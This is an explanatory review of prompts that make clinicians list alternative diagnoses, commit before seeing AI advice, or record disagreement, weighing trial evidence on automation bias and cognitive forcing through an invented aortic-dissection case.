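# Prompts that make clinicians list alternative diagnoses or record disagreement with AI advice

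## What are these prompts, and what failure are they meant to prevent?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a doctor or nurse advice about a particular patient, such as a likely diagnosis, a warning about a drug, or a reading of a scan. Physicians can now also type a patient's history into a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and get back a diagnosis with reasons in fluent prose. The advice is often right, but when it is wrong, the main safeguard is the clinician, who is supposed to notice the error and overrule it.

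Some clinical AI tools include, or could include, a step meant to strengthen this safeguard. The clinician has to name other diagnoses that would fit, enter an opinion before the AI's answer appears, or state whether they agree with the AI and, if not, why. Most of these steps are forms of cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick judgement and makes the person reason deliberately. Medicine adopted this idea before language models existed.

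Few trials have tested these prompts directly by giving clinicians wrong AI advice and comparing those who were prompted with those who were not. Much of the case for the prompts therefore relies on studies of diagnosis without AI or on experiments with users who are not clinicians, and those results may not apply to doctors who are shown an AI's answer.

### A patient with chest pain

In an invented case, a 58-year-old man comes to an emergency department with sudden, severe chest pain that has spread to his back. His electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, shows ST elevation, a pattern that usually means a blocked coronary artery. A nurse measures his blood pressure in both arms and enters readings that differ by 30 points. The physician pastes the notes into an AI tool, which suggests a heart attack and recommends anti-clotting drugs.

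The man has an aortic dissection, a tear in the inner wall of the body's main artery that lets blood force the layers of the wall apart. The tear has reached the opening of a coronary artery, so his heart muscle is short of blood. The ECG correctly shows this shortage but is misleading about its cause.

Doctors make this mistake without AI. Asouhidou and Asteri (2009), in *Acute aortic dissection*, reviewed 49 patients at a Greek hospital and found that doctors had first misdiagnosed 15 of them, 12 with heart attacks. A larger Swedish study, *A missed diagnosis of acute aortic syndrome is associated with ischaemic ECG*, searched 630,275 emergency visits from 2017 and 2018 and found 98 cases of dissection or closely related conditions. Emergency departments initially missed 16 of these. ST changes like the invented patient's appeared in 43% of the missed cases and 15% of the others.

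The error delays surgery for aortic dissection, and every hour without treatment adds 1 to 3 percentage points of mortality, according to *Related factors affecting misdiagnosis of aortic dissection*. Treatment for a heart attack is also dangerous for these patients. Anti-clotting drugs raise the risk of bleeding in the operation they need, and clot-dissolving drugs raise mortality significantly, according to *Type-A aortic dissection manifesting as acute inferior myocardial infarction*.

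The patient's safeguard is the differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain his findings, usually ranked by likelihood. His might include heart attack, pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung), pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart) and aortic dissection. Dissection belongs near the bottom by likelihood, since *Clinical recognition of acute aortic dissections* cites a figure of one case per 980 emergency patients with acute chest pain. It is on the list because missing it can kill the patient and a CT scan of the aorta can find it. The same study used the first differential in each patient's notes to determine whether doctors had suspected dissection. This seems sensible, because doctors who haven't thought of dissection won't order a scan for it.

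Several habits can keep dissection off the list. Anchoring is giving too much weight to the first answer. If the triage note already reads "probable heart attack", the physician may bend every later finding toward it, and the AI can anchor too, since it works from the same note. Premature closure is ending the search once one diagnosis seems good enough. The physician sees the ST elevation, accepts a heart attack as the explanation, and never asks why the two arms differ. Both biases can occur without AI. *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* cites retrospective studies that attribute about three-quarters of diagnostic errors partly to biases, though reviewers who know how a case ended will find bias more easily than the doctor could have at the time.

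Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that separates two errors. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when the physician gives the anti-clotting drugs because the AI suggested a heart attack. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when she overlooks the blood pressures because the AI's answer did not mention them.

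The two errors occur together in the chest-pain case, but they can also occur separately. Suppose the physician had asked the AI only to check a chest X-ray, and it had returned "no urgent finding" although the film showed a widened aorta. The AI would have failed to warn her without giving her a wrong diagnosis to reject. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that automation bias seems to be strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal, as it does here.

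Both errors have occurred in experiments. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested people who prescribed with computer alerts. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect decision support raised them by 86.6%. When the system gave no alert for a prescribing error, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no alerts. These results concern drug alerts, not diagnosis.

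On diagnosis, the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* highlights a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong; for very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The AI was simulated and wrong unusually often, so these results do not transfer directly to a working clinic, but they suggest that expertise alone is not enough to protect clinicians from wrong advice.

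### Four designs on the same patient

An alternatives prompt requires the physician to think of other diagnoses herself. While the AI's answer is on the screen, and before the software accepts an order for anti-clotting drugs, a box opens for her to enter two other diagnoses that could fit. Stricter versions also require a finding for and a finding against each diagnosis. Looking for a finding against a heart attack might lead her to notice the two blood pressures. A hospital can block the order until the box is filled in, but the software can hardly judge what she enters, so she can type "reflux" and "muscle strain" and carry on. The prompt also does little for a physician who doesn't think of dissection.

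In a commit-first workflow, the physician enters her own diagnosis before the software shows the AI's, so the AI can't influence her initial opinion. The opposite order is called an AI-first workflow. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* quotes Xu, a researcher who found that people, including physicians, deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first.

If she entered "dissection, needs CT", the AI's suggestion of a heart attack conflicts with her diagnosis, and she has to resolve the disagreement. If she entered "heart attack", the AI's answer is a false confirmation, meaning that it matches her mistake and so strengthens it. Skipping the entry is difficult when the software withholds its answer until she has typed something, but a hurried physician can type one word or ask another chatbot on her phone.

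The software can also write the list when it answers. It might give a ranked list of heart attack, unstable angina, pulmonary embolism, pericarditis and aortic dissection, with reasons for each. The physician has no field to fill in and can read only the top line before closing the window. Unlike the other prompts, this one offers material for reflection without requiring any. It can suggest a diagnosis she would not have considered. But the same system writes both the answer and the alternatives, so if the triage note has anchored the AI on the heart, dissection may be missing from the list.

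A disagreement record comes last in the sequence. After reading the advice, and usually while settling on a plan, the physician marks whether she agrees with it and, if not, writes why. If only disagreement requires a written reason, disagreeing takes more work than the single click needed to agree, which encourages a tired doctor to agree without much thought. Requiring a reason either way removes that incentive but adds typing. Hospitals can make the field compulsory or optional, but if it is optional, mostly physicians who already had doubts will fill it in.

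A tool can combine these steps, for instance by asking for a diagnosis first and a reason for disagreement afterwards. The steps also differ in which of the two errors they could plausibly prevent. A disagreement record requires an AI recommendation, so it suits commission errors but is little help with a finding that the AI never mentioned. An alternatives prompt or an early commitment at least sends the physician back to the patient's own findings, which include the blood pressures the AI didn't mention.

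The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites research from outside medicine in which making users think slowly and deliberately counteracted shortcuts such as anchoring on the first suggestion. It adds that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. This gives reason to expect that a prompt's wording and placement matter, and to be cautious about applying results from one setting to another.

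### Counting what a prompt does

Two rates describe how a clinician handles AI advice. The detection rate is the share of wrong AI recommendations that the clinician rejects. The retention rate is the share of correct ones that the clinician accepts. The table shows four imaginary physicians who each receive 100 recommendations, 20 wrong and 80 correct.

| Imaginary physician | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Detection rate | Correct advice accepted (of 80) | Retention rate |
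|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0% | 80 | 100% |
| Works without a prompt | 5 | 25% | 76 | 95% |
| Becomes more suspicious of all advice | 12 | 60% | 60 | 75% |
| Becomes better at telling wrong advice from right | 12 | 60% | 76 | 95% |

The last two physicians have the same detection rate, so a study that reported only that rate would not show the difference between them. Compared with the physician who has no prompt, the suspicious one catches seven more errors but also rejects 16 more correct recommendations. Retention alone is just as misleading, because the physician who accepts everything scores 100%.

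Whether the prompt does more good than harm depends on how often the AI is wrong. If five recommendations in 100 were wrong instead of 20, and the rates stayed the same, the suspicious physician would catch about two more errors than the one without a prompt and refuse 19 more correct recommendations. The balance also depends on how much harm a refusal does. An unneeded CT scan of the aorta costs money and exposes the patient to contrast dye, which is minor compared with a missed dissection, but delaying treatment for a real heart attack is serious. Judging a prompt therefore requires knowing both how often physicians catch wrong recommendations and how often they refuse correct ones.

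Some evidence suggests that, without a prompt, physicians are better at retention than at detection. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging in the diagnosis* describes a study in which physicians were more likely to accept correct diagnostic suggestions than to reject incorrect ones. A prompt therefore has more room to improve detection than retention, but it could also reduce retention more than detection.

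Neither rate measures whether the patient ends up with the right diagnosis. Suppose the physician rejects the suggestion of a heart attack and diagnoses pulmonary embolism instead. Her detection rate goes up because she rejected a wrong recommendation. But dissection is also commonly mistaken for pulmonary embolism, which is again treated with anti-clotting drugs, so the man is no better off. The detection rate also leaves out most omission errors, because when a warning never appears, there is no recommendation to reject. Studies therefore need to measure the accuracy of the final diagnosis as well, though that alone doesn't show how the clinician handled the advice.

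### What wrong advice did to trained physicians

Bengio and colleagues list AI literacy, which means teaching people to use AI systems effectively and judge their output, among the possible mitigations for over-reliance. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues, measured how wrong AI advice affected physicians who already had such training. The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025 and did not test any prompt.

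The 44 participants had each completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write requests to them and how to evaluate their answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, alongside their usual reference sources, and were free to ignore them. The recommendations were unaltered for the 22 physicians in the control arm, but the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six for the other 22. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes these errors as "subtle yet clinically significant" and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

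For each case, the physicians listed their three leading diagnoses with findings for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which study arm each came from. The registry entry gives 18 points for the most accurate top diagnosis and 9 for a reasonable one, but only 1 for each plausible diagnosis on the list, so the composite score depends heavily on the final answer. An earlier registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), allotted only 2 points to the top diagnosis.

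Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average (standard deviation 19.7), and those whose recommendations contained errors scored 73.3% (standard deviation 30.5). After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the top diagnosis alone, the averages were 90.5% and 76.1%, and the adjusted difference was 18.3 points (interval 10.0 to 26.6). The researchers had planned for 25 physicians per arm and a smallest detectable difference of 8 points. The result is clear for a trial of this size, since even the low end of the main interval is just above 8 points.

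The averages probably understate the effect of reading a wrong recommendation, because only three of the six cases in the error arm contained one and some physicians never consulted ChatGPT. If the other three cases were unaffected, the adjusted difference on the altered cases would be about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT.

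It is less clear how much of the gap is harm, because no group worked without AI. On the three altered cases, the control group received the unaltered advice, so the gap combines the damage from wrong advice with the lack of help from sound advice. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the misled physicians did worse than they would have done alone. A different experiment makes harm plausible. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI support raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold, and incorrect recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below baseline.

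Qazi and colleagues reasonably attribute the loss to automation bias, but scores alone cannot show whether a physician copied the AI's answer or weighed it carefully and found it persuasive. The difference matters for prompts because forced reflection might help only the physician who copied. The trial graded accuracy but did not report detection or retention rates. Its cases were on paper, its physicians all worked in one country, and an AI that errs in half of its answers may make people warier than one that rarely errs. GPT-4o is now an old model, but that seems a smaller concern because the researchers planted the errors themselves.

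Most importantly, the trial compared two kinds of advice and did not test any safeguards, though the same group later ran a trial of warning cues. However, every physician in both arms had to complete an answer form listing three diagnoses, with findings for and against each, which is very close to a strict alternatives prompt. Those who received wrong advice still lost 14 points, so this kind of form does not give full protection, at least when physicians can see the AI's recommendation while filling it in. It is unknown whether the form gave some protection, because no physician in the trial worked without it.

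## Does listing alternatives reduce diagnostic error when no AI is involved?

The trial by Qazi and colleagues did not settle whether listing several diagnoses protects doctors from error. Older experiments, in which participants had no AI to consult, compared people who had to consider alternatives with people who did not. Nearly all the findings come from written or simulated cases. The average benefit was small. Simply asking for more diagnoses helped little, but requiring doctors to test each diagnosis against the patient's findings helped more, mainly on difficult cases and for people who already knew the diseases involved.

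### Where the idea comes from

Many psychologists distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. An emergency physician who sees a warm, red, painful leg in a patient with diabetes may recognise cellulitis, a skin infection, within seconds. That speed is useful in a busy department. But Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues (2020) point out in *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* that the same leg could have a clot in a deep vein, which the physician might suspect only after learning of the patient's recent surgery and use of contraceptive pills.

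The emergency physician Pat Croskerry proposed that clinicians could learn to notice when fast thinking was likely to mislead them, and then switch to slow thinking. He catalogued 32 biases that may arise in diagnosis, and his cognitive forcing strategies are rules for countering them. One rule is to look for a second fracture after finding the first on an X-ray of the hand. Applying these rules unaided is demanding because the physician has to know the bias, detect it in herself, decide to intervene and choose the right remedy. Hartigan and colleagues also note that biases operate below awareness.

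A diagnostic time-out is a pause in which the clinician re-examines the working diagnosis and considers others. A department can tie it to a fixed moment, such as the decision to admit a patient, so that clinicians don't have to notice a bias before they pause.

Checklists also give clinicians an external reminder, so they don't have to rely on memory. A general checklist lists steps that apply to any patient, such as pausing to reflect or considering alternatives. A differential diagnosis checklist names possible causes of one complaint, such as breathlessness. The general checklist is easier to use widely, but clinicians have to come up with the diagnoses themselves.

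### Deliberate reflection, step by step

Sílvia Mamede and Henk Schmidt, who study medical education in Rotterdam, developed a stricter procedure called deliberate reflection. Mamede and Schmidt, in *Deliberate reflection and clinical reasoning*, illustrate it with a 48-year-old former heavy smoker who suddenly became short of breath on the stairs, with a cough and a tight chest. He had had two similar attacks in the past month and felt well between them. The doctor or student works through the case as follows:

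1. Read the case and write down a first diagnosis.
2. List the findings that support it.
3. List the findings that speak against it.
4. List the findings that should be present if it were correct but are absent.
5. Name an alternative diagnosis and repeat steps 2 to 4 for it, then do the same for any others.
6. Rank the diagnoses by likelihood and choose a final one.

A fourth-year medical student completed the exercise for this patient. The table gives some of the student's entries.

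| Diagnosis | Findings for | Findings against | Expected but absent | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | Wheezing; attacks after exercise; recovery between attacks | Age at onset; no allergies; no family history | Use of extra muscles to breathe; prolonged breathing out | 1 |
| Pulmonary embolism | Breathlessness; chest tightness | Clear X-ray; normal neck veins | Coughing up blood; risk factors such as immobility | 2 |
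| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | Long history of smoking; middle age | Symptoms come and go | Phlegm; a persistent cough | 3 |

The student kept asthma in first place, as the procedure allows. The procedure is meant to make people check a first impression, whether or not they change it.

Step 4 goes beyond the answer form in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, which asked only for findings for and against. A missing finding is easy to overlook because nothing in the notes draws attention to it. In *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, Kuhn, Mamede and colleagues (2022) suggest that fully analysing one diagnosis before thinking of the next might be important for the procedure to work.

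The physician seeing the man with the torn aorta will list his two different blood pressures as evidence against a heart attack only if she knows that a heart attack does not normally cause such a difference.

### What happened when people had to reflect

In the first experiments on deliberate reflection, residents in internal medicine (qualified doctors training in a specialty) diagnosed some cases as fast as they could and others using the full reflection procedure. According to Mamede and Schmidt, reflection substantially raised their accuracy on complex cases and made no difference on straightforward ones. In a second experiment, which also included medical students, reflection raised the residents' accuracy on complex cases by more than 35%. Compared with answering by intuition, it raised the students' accuracy on simple cases but lowered it on complex ones.

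Other experiments first biased doctors toward a wrong diagnosis. In one, residents read a Wikipedia page about either Legionnaires' disease or Q fever. Later that day they diagnosed patients whose illnesses resembled that disease, and made more mistakes than residents who had not read about it. This is availability bias, the tendency to overrate a diagnosis that comes easily to mind. When the misled residents then used deliberate reflection, their accuracy returned to the level of the residents who had not been misled. Reflection also corrected errors that researchers induced with striking but misleading symptoms.

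These are the best results for any prompt in this section, but most of the research came from Mamede and Schmidt's programme, as they acknowledge. Evidence from students is mixed. Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, tested 61 final-year students on skin conditions and found that reflection improved accuracy. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, tested short and long versions of a similar exercise with 186 students, and neither improved accuracy over first impressions.

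In an earlier review, *Reflection in Medical Diagnosis*, Mamede and Schmidt (2017) concluded that reflection helped most when specific instructions made doctors confront the evidence in the case, while looser forms gave contradictory results. Loose instructions cannot fully explain the null result in the 186 students, because their exercise also asked for confirming and disconfirming evidence. They may have known too little to use the exercise well, though the dermatology students apparently knew enough.

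### A bare prompt and a ready-made list

The closest test of a simple alternatives prompt is *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021), a randomized experiment with 90 fourth-year medical students in Berlin. Each student diagnosed six simulated patients with breathlessness, choosing from 30 examinations and tests before giving a diagnosis. The control group received no further instruction. A second group had to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered. A third group did the same with a printed list of 17 possible diagnoses, which included the right one for half of their cases. The researchers told this group that the right diagnosis might not be on the list.

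| Condition | Right diagnosis on the student's own list | Right final diagnosis | Time per case (min:s) | Confidence (10–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | No list required | 49% | 2:59 | 59 |
| Prompt to list and rank | 69% | 53% | 3:28 | 65 |
| Prompt and printed list with the right diagnosis | 89% | 75% | 3:52 | 73 |
| Prompt and printed list without it | 66% | 43% | 4:20 | 68 |

The prompt to list alternatives, used alone, raised accuracy by an estimated 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −5 to 14), so it may have had no effect. Students given this prompt listed fewer than four diagnoses per case, about as many as people in earlier studies considered without being asked. They left the correct diagnosis off the list in 31% of cases, and in others they listed it but chose a different one.

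The printed list greatly improved accuracy when it contained the correct diagnosis. When it did not, students given the list were slightly less accurate than the control group, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They were more confident than the control group in both cases. The study tested students on prototypical cases, so experienced doctors facing unusual patients might respond differently.

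Some other tests of checklists had similar results, but not all did. AHRQ's *Content-Specific Checklists* summarises a 2013 experiment by Shimizu and colleagues in which a differential diagnosis checklist improved medical students' accuracy, particularly on difficult cases. A general checklist meant to counter bias had no significant effect. But in *Diagnostic Errors*, a study of trainees in oral and facial surgery, those who used differential diagnosis checklists made about as many mistakes as those who did not (p = 0.56).

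### A forcing tool on bias-inducing cases

*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) reports a randomized trial of a checklist called SLOW. It reminds doctors to ask whether they are sure (S) and whether anything is lacking (L), and to consider the opposite (O) and the worst-case scenario (W). Doctors and medical students solved ten online cases, each written to trigger a particular bias. The intervention group had to complete the checklist after each case before moving on.

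The intervention group got an average of 2.8 cases right and the control group 3.1. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.94 fewer correct cases to 0.45 more. This excludes the gain of 10 percentage points, or one case in ten, that the researchers had planned for.

The trial has serious weaknesses. It recruited 300 people, but about three-quarters dropped out or gave unusable answers, and people who finish an anonymous online quiz may differ from those who leave. The planned sample was 168, but the analysis included only 76 participants according to the text, or 74 (37 in each group) according to the table of their characteristics.

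The SLOW group also did not take significantly longer than the control group (about 25 minutes versus 23). O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether participants simply clicked through the checklist. The result is therefore weak evidence against careful reflection, but useful evidence of what can happen when software asks people to reflect.

In separate interviews, 20 doctors and students thought aloud while solving the cases, and most of them used the tool. Many of those who had made mistakes reconsidered after the prompt and added precautions to their plans. The researchers judged these plans safer even when the diagnosis had not improved. That is plausible, because a doctor who still thinks the patient is having a heart attack might order a scan to rule out the worst alternative. But the researchers did not measure harm to patients in these interviews, and thinking aloud may itself slow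 people down.

### The average across trials

Reviews of this literature are more favourable than the individual null results. Lambe, O'Reilly and Kelly (2016), in *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning*, found that cognitive forcing and guided reflection consistently improved reasoning. A later meta-analysis, *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022), combined 29 controlled experiments with 2,732 students and medical professionals. The experiments' results varied widely, but they were more consistent after the reviewers removed three studies that had given participants training with the tool. The remaining studies showed a gain in diagnostic accuracy of 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29).

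A gain of that size would move an average participant from the 50th to about the 58th percentile of people working without a tool. Judging by the spread of scores in the SLOW trial, the same gain there would be roughly 0.3 of a case out of ten. The trial's confidence interval includes that figure, so its null result is compatible with the small average benefit.

The reviewers call the improvement small but clinically important, and suggest that hospitals could use such tools routinely. That suggestion seems premature. The meta-analysis pooled different tools and found no feature that predicted a larger benefit, so hospitals can learn little from it about which prompt to choose. Hartigan and colleagues describe the wider evidence as mostly small, single-centre studies of students and residents in laboratory settings. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research*, a more recent overview, likewise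 reports that researchers have studied diagnostic thinking mainly in experiments and simulations.

### Teaching people about bias beforehand

Teaching has a worse record than prompts at reducing diagnostic error. A prompt requires a step while the clinician is working on a patient, whereas teaching depends on the clinician remembering the lesson weeks later and recognising that it applies.

In *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues gave 145 senior medical students at McMaster University a 90-minute seminar on cognitive forcing strategies. The seminar covered availability bias and the habit of stopping the search after finding one diagnosis. A control group of 46 had the same 90 minutes for private study. More than three weeks later, the students diagnosed six test cases as part of a larger examination.

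In cases with two diagnoses, 52% of the trained students and 48% of the control group looked for the second. In cases where a common diagnosis was tempting but wrong, 45% of each group found the right one. One of those cases was an ECG of pericarditis that students could mistake for a heart attack.

The study also included two cases with only one diagnosis, to see whether training made students search too much. It did not, but 64% of the trained students and 77% of the control group reported a second diagnosis that was not there. Both groups were at least as likely to report a second diagnosis in these cases as in cases that had two. Searching further is of limited value to people who cannot tell whether what they find is real.

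The researchers assigned whole teaching rotations to training or control without randomizing them, and the groups came from different school years. With 46 controls, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The delay before the test probably doesn't explain the lack of a measured benefit, since a smaller pilot by the same group had found no effect immediately after training.

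Teaching residents deliberate reflection also did not measurably improve their later diagnoses. Kuhn and colleagues randomized general practice residents to learn the method or to diagnose cases as usual. The first group studied worked examples and then explained the method on video, and most of the usable recordings contained a correct explanation. One to three weeks later, both groups diagnosed four new cases without being told to reflect. On a scale where 1 is fully correct, the trained group averaged 0.59 and the control group 0.51, a difference chance could easily explain. Counterarguments and alternatives made up 31% of the trained group's recorded thoughts and 29% of the control group's. Only 56 of 99 residents completed both sessions, so the study could have missed a small effect.

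Some teaching has worked better. *Teaching medical students to apply deliberate reflection* (2024) reports that students who learned the method reasoned more reflectively on later cases, although more reflection does not guarantee more correct diagnoses. Hartigan and colleagues also describe a randomized trial by Jenkins in which mental health professionals who had learned about bias made fewer errors on written cases of possible childhood bipolar disorder. The cases targeted specific errors, which may have made the lesson easier to apply. If a hospital wants clinicians to reflect, the safer choice is to ask them to do so during the case.

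### Hasty reasoning or missing knowledge?

Researchers disagree about why diagnoses go wrong, and how much any prompt can achieve depends on the cause. Some argue that doctors usually know enough but settle on a diagnosis too soon. *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing* (Ginsburg, 2025), a teaching paper for emergency medicine, attributes medical errors largely to cognition rather than lack of knowledge. If that is right, a well-timed prompt should help doctors reach many correct diagnoses they would otherwise miss.

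Geoffrey Norman of McMaster University, a co-author of the seminar study, and his colleagues argue that missing knowledge matters more than haste. They also argue that slow thinking is not reliably better, because a doctor can reason carefully from a mistaken belief. On this view, telling clinicians to think again mostly gives them more time with the same inadequate knowledge. They accept that haste and ignorance probably both contribute to errors, so the dispute is over their relative importance.

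Retrospective reviews of real errors seem to favour the first side, but their percentages deserve little weight. In one set of malpractice claims over missed or delayed emergency diagnoses, which Hartigan and colleagues cite, reviewers identified cognitive factors such as mistakes in judgement in 96% of cases. But Norman and colleagues describe an experiment in which specialists in diagnostic error looked for biases in other doctors' reasoning. The specialists hardly agreed with one another, and they found twice as many biases when they learned that the diagnosis was wrong, although the reasoning was identical.

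The availability experiments are much better evidence that haste causes diagnostic errors. Deliberate reflection gave the misled residents no new medical facts, yet their accuracy recovered, so they must have already had the necessary knowledge and failed to use it. The residents' gains on complex cases support the same conclusion.

Several results favour Norman's side. In a study that Hartigan and colleagues describe, residents who were told to slow down took longer but were no more accurate. The students' worse performance when they reflected on complex cases is also what one would expect if reflection depends on knowledge. Sherbino and colleagues also cite their earlier finding that quicker diagnoses were more often correct, but this is weaker evidence because people take longer over cases they don't understand.

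The null result for SLOW is harder to explain. O'Sullivan and Schofield say they designed their cases to need no advanced knowledge. If they succeeded, a lack of knowledge does not explain the errors, but the prompt still did not correct them.

Kämmer and colleagues interpret their checklist result as support for supplying specific knowledge instead of general advice about bias. The result does show that naming the right disease helps far more than asking people to think of it. But the printed list contained only names, not descriptions of how each disease presents, so students who picked the right one must already have known something about it. Many of them needed a reminder, which suggests a failure of recall, a problem somewhere between missing knowledge and bias.

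Mamede and Schmidt similarly, and tentatively, suggest that reflection activates and reorganises what a doctor already knows, so its value depends on how hard the case is for that particular doctor. This explanation fits the results better than either extreme. A prompt can help a doctor who knows about aortic dissection but has not thought of it, though it can do little for one who has never learned how dissection presents.

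### What carries over to AI advice

Some of these results should also apply when an AI gives advice. A box for "other diagnoses" is unlikely to achieve much by itself. There is better evidence for asking clinicians which findings don't fit, though they still need to know enough to answer. A printed list that omits the right disease can make people more confident without making them more accurate, and computer-generated lists may do the same.

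The size of the benefit in these experiments does not carry over to AI-assisted diagnosis, because people were checking their own diagnoses and nobody had given them a confident answer about the patient. The Wikipedia page misled residents, but it contained no claim about the cases they later diagnosed. An AI tool names a disease for the specific patient and gives reasons. A physician who has to list findings that support a diagnosis can copy them from the screen, and her "first diagnosis" may be the AI's unless a commit-first workflow makes her record her own before seeing the AI's. Researchers have tested that workflow separately.

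The experiments without AI also cannot measure retention, because participants had no AI advice to keep or reject. Some students did worse after reflecting on complex cases, which suggests that a prompt can lead people to abandon good answers, but this result does not show how often physicians would abandon a correct AI recommendation.

These prompts may in one respect be better suited to AI errors than to ordinary errors. A doctor working alone may miss a diagnosis because she doesn't know the disease, but a doctor who would have been right without the AI's wrong advice already has the knowledge needed to reject it. The residents who had read the Wikipedia page were in a similar position, and reflection worked well for them. Only trials with wrong AI advice can show whether it works as well against an AI's explicit recommendation.

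## Does deciding before seeing the AI's answer help clinicians catch its mistakes?

In a commit-first workflow, doctors record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, so the answer can't influence it. The clearest evidence that this kind of step reduces acceptance of wrong advice comes from non-clinicians. Two recent randomized experiments compared commit-first and AI-first workflows among physicians, and neither found a clear difference in overall accuracy. Neither reported how often physicians caught the AI's mistakes in each workflow, so it is still unknown whether committing first helps clinicians catch them. In one of the experiments, the AI tended to repeat the diagnoses the physician had just entered, which can defeat the purpose of committing first.

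Recording a diagnosis before seeing the AI's can help a physician notice when the two conflict. But people tend to defend opinions they have stated. If the physician defends a wrong diagnosis against correct advice, the workflow lowers her retention rate.

### An experiment with meals and online workers

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, took cognitive forcing from research on medical decisions and applied it to AI advice. Online workers looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace with one lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and was sometimes wrong.

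The researchers built three forcing designs. In one, a commit-first workflow, participants made their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change it. In another, they had to wait for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they asked. Other participants saw the suggestion immediately, in one of two simple formats meant to explain it, or had no AI.

*To Trust or to Think* found that the forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance among the 199 participants compared with the simple formats. Overreliance here means accepting the AI's suggestion when it is wrong, so reducing it means participants caught more of the AI's mistakes. But the main comparison groups the three forcing designs together, so it is better evidence for interrupting people in general than for making them commit to an answer first.

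Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. A hospital that chose between prompts based on staff preference might therefore pick the least protective one.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that the forcing designs helped people more, on average, if they had a higher need for cognition, which is the inclination to take on effortful thinking. The people least inclined to check advice therefore seem to gain least from a step that asks them to, which is a problem if the step is meant as a safeguard. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes need for cognition as a stable personality trait, so better wording on a prompt is unlikely to change it.

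Physicians might do better than online workers because they have relevant knowledge and their patient could die, or worse because they have less time and have learned to answer quickly. An experiment on carbohydrates cannot show which matters more.

### Forcing does not always work

*Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, a paper on decision support in depression care, noted that researchers had not explored how forcing strategies might affect psychiatric decisions. Shrika Vejandla and colleagues later tested these strategies on judgements of violence risk in mental health emergencies, in an experiment with 373 participants. According to a summary by Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) in *AI Watchdog*, three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced. The failure was greatest among participants low in need for cognition, which fits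 the pattern in the 2021 experiment.

The summary in *AI Watchdog* does not identify the participants as clinicians, so it is safest to treat the result as evidence about non-clinicians. The result also concerns biased advice, which may be harder to catch than an ordinary mistake. If an AI overstates the risk of violence for one group of patients, each recommendation can look plausible on its own, and the bias is visible only across many cases. A person who has committed to an opinion about one patient has nothing comparable to the aortic patient's two blood pressures to contradict the AI.

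Another experiment on mental health emergencies suggests that the form of the advice may matter as well as its timing. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports on 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts who decided whether to send medical or police help. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the AI only flagged features of the situation, without recommending a choice, their decisions stayed unbiased. The experiment directly tested how clinicians respond to bad AI advice, but it did not test whether deciding before seeing the advice helps.

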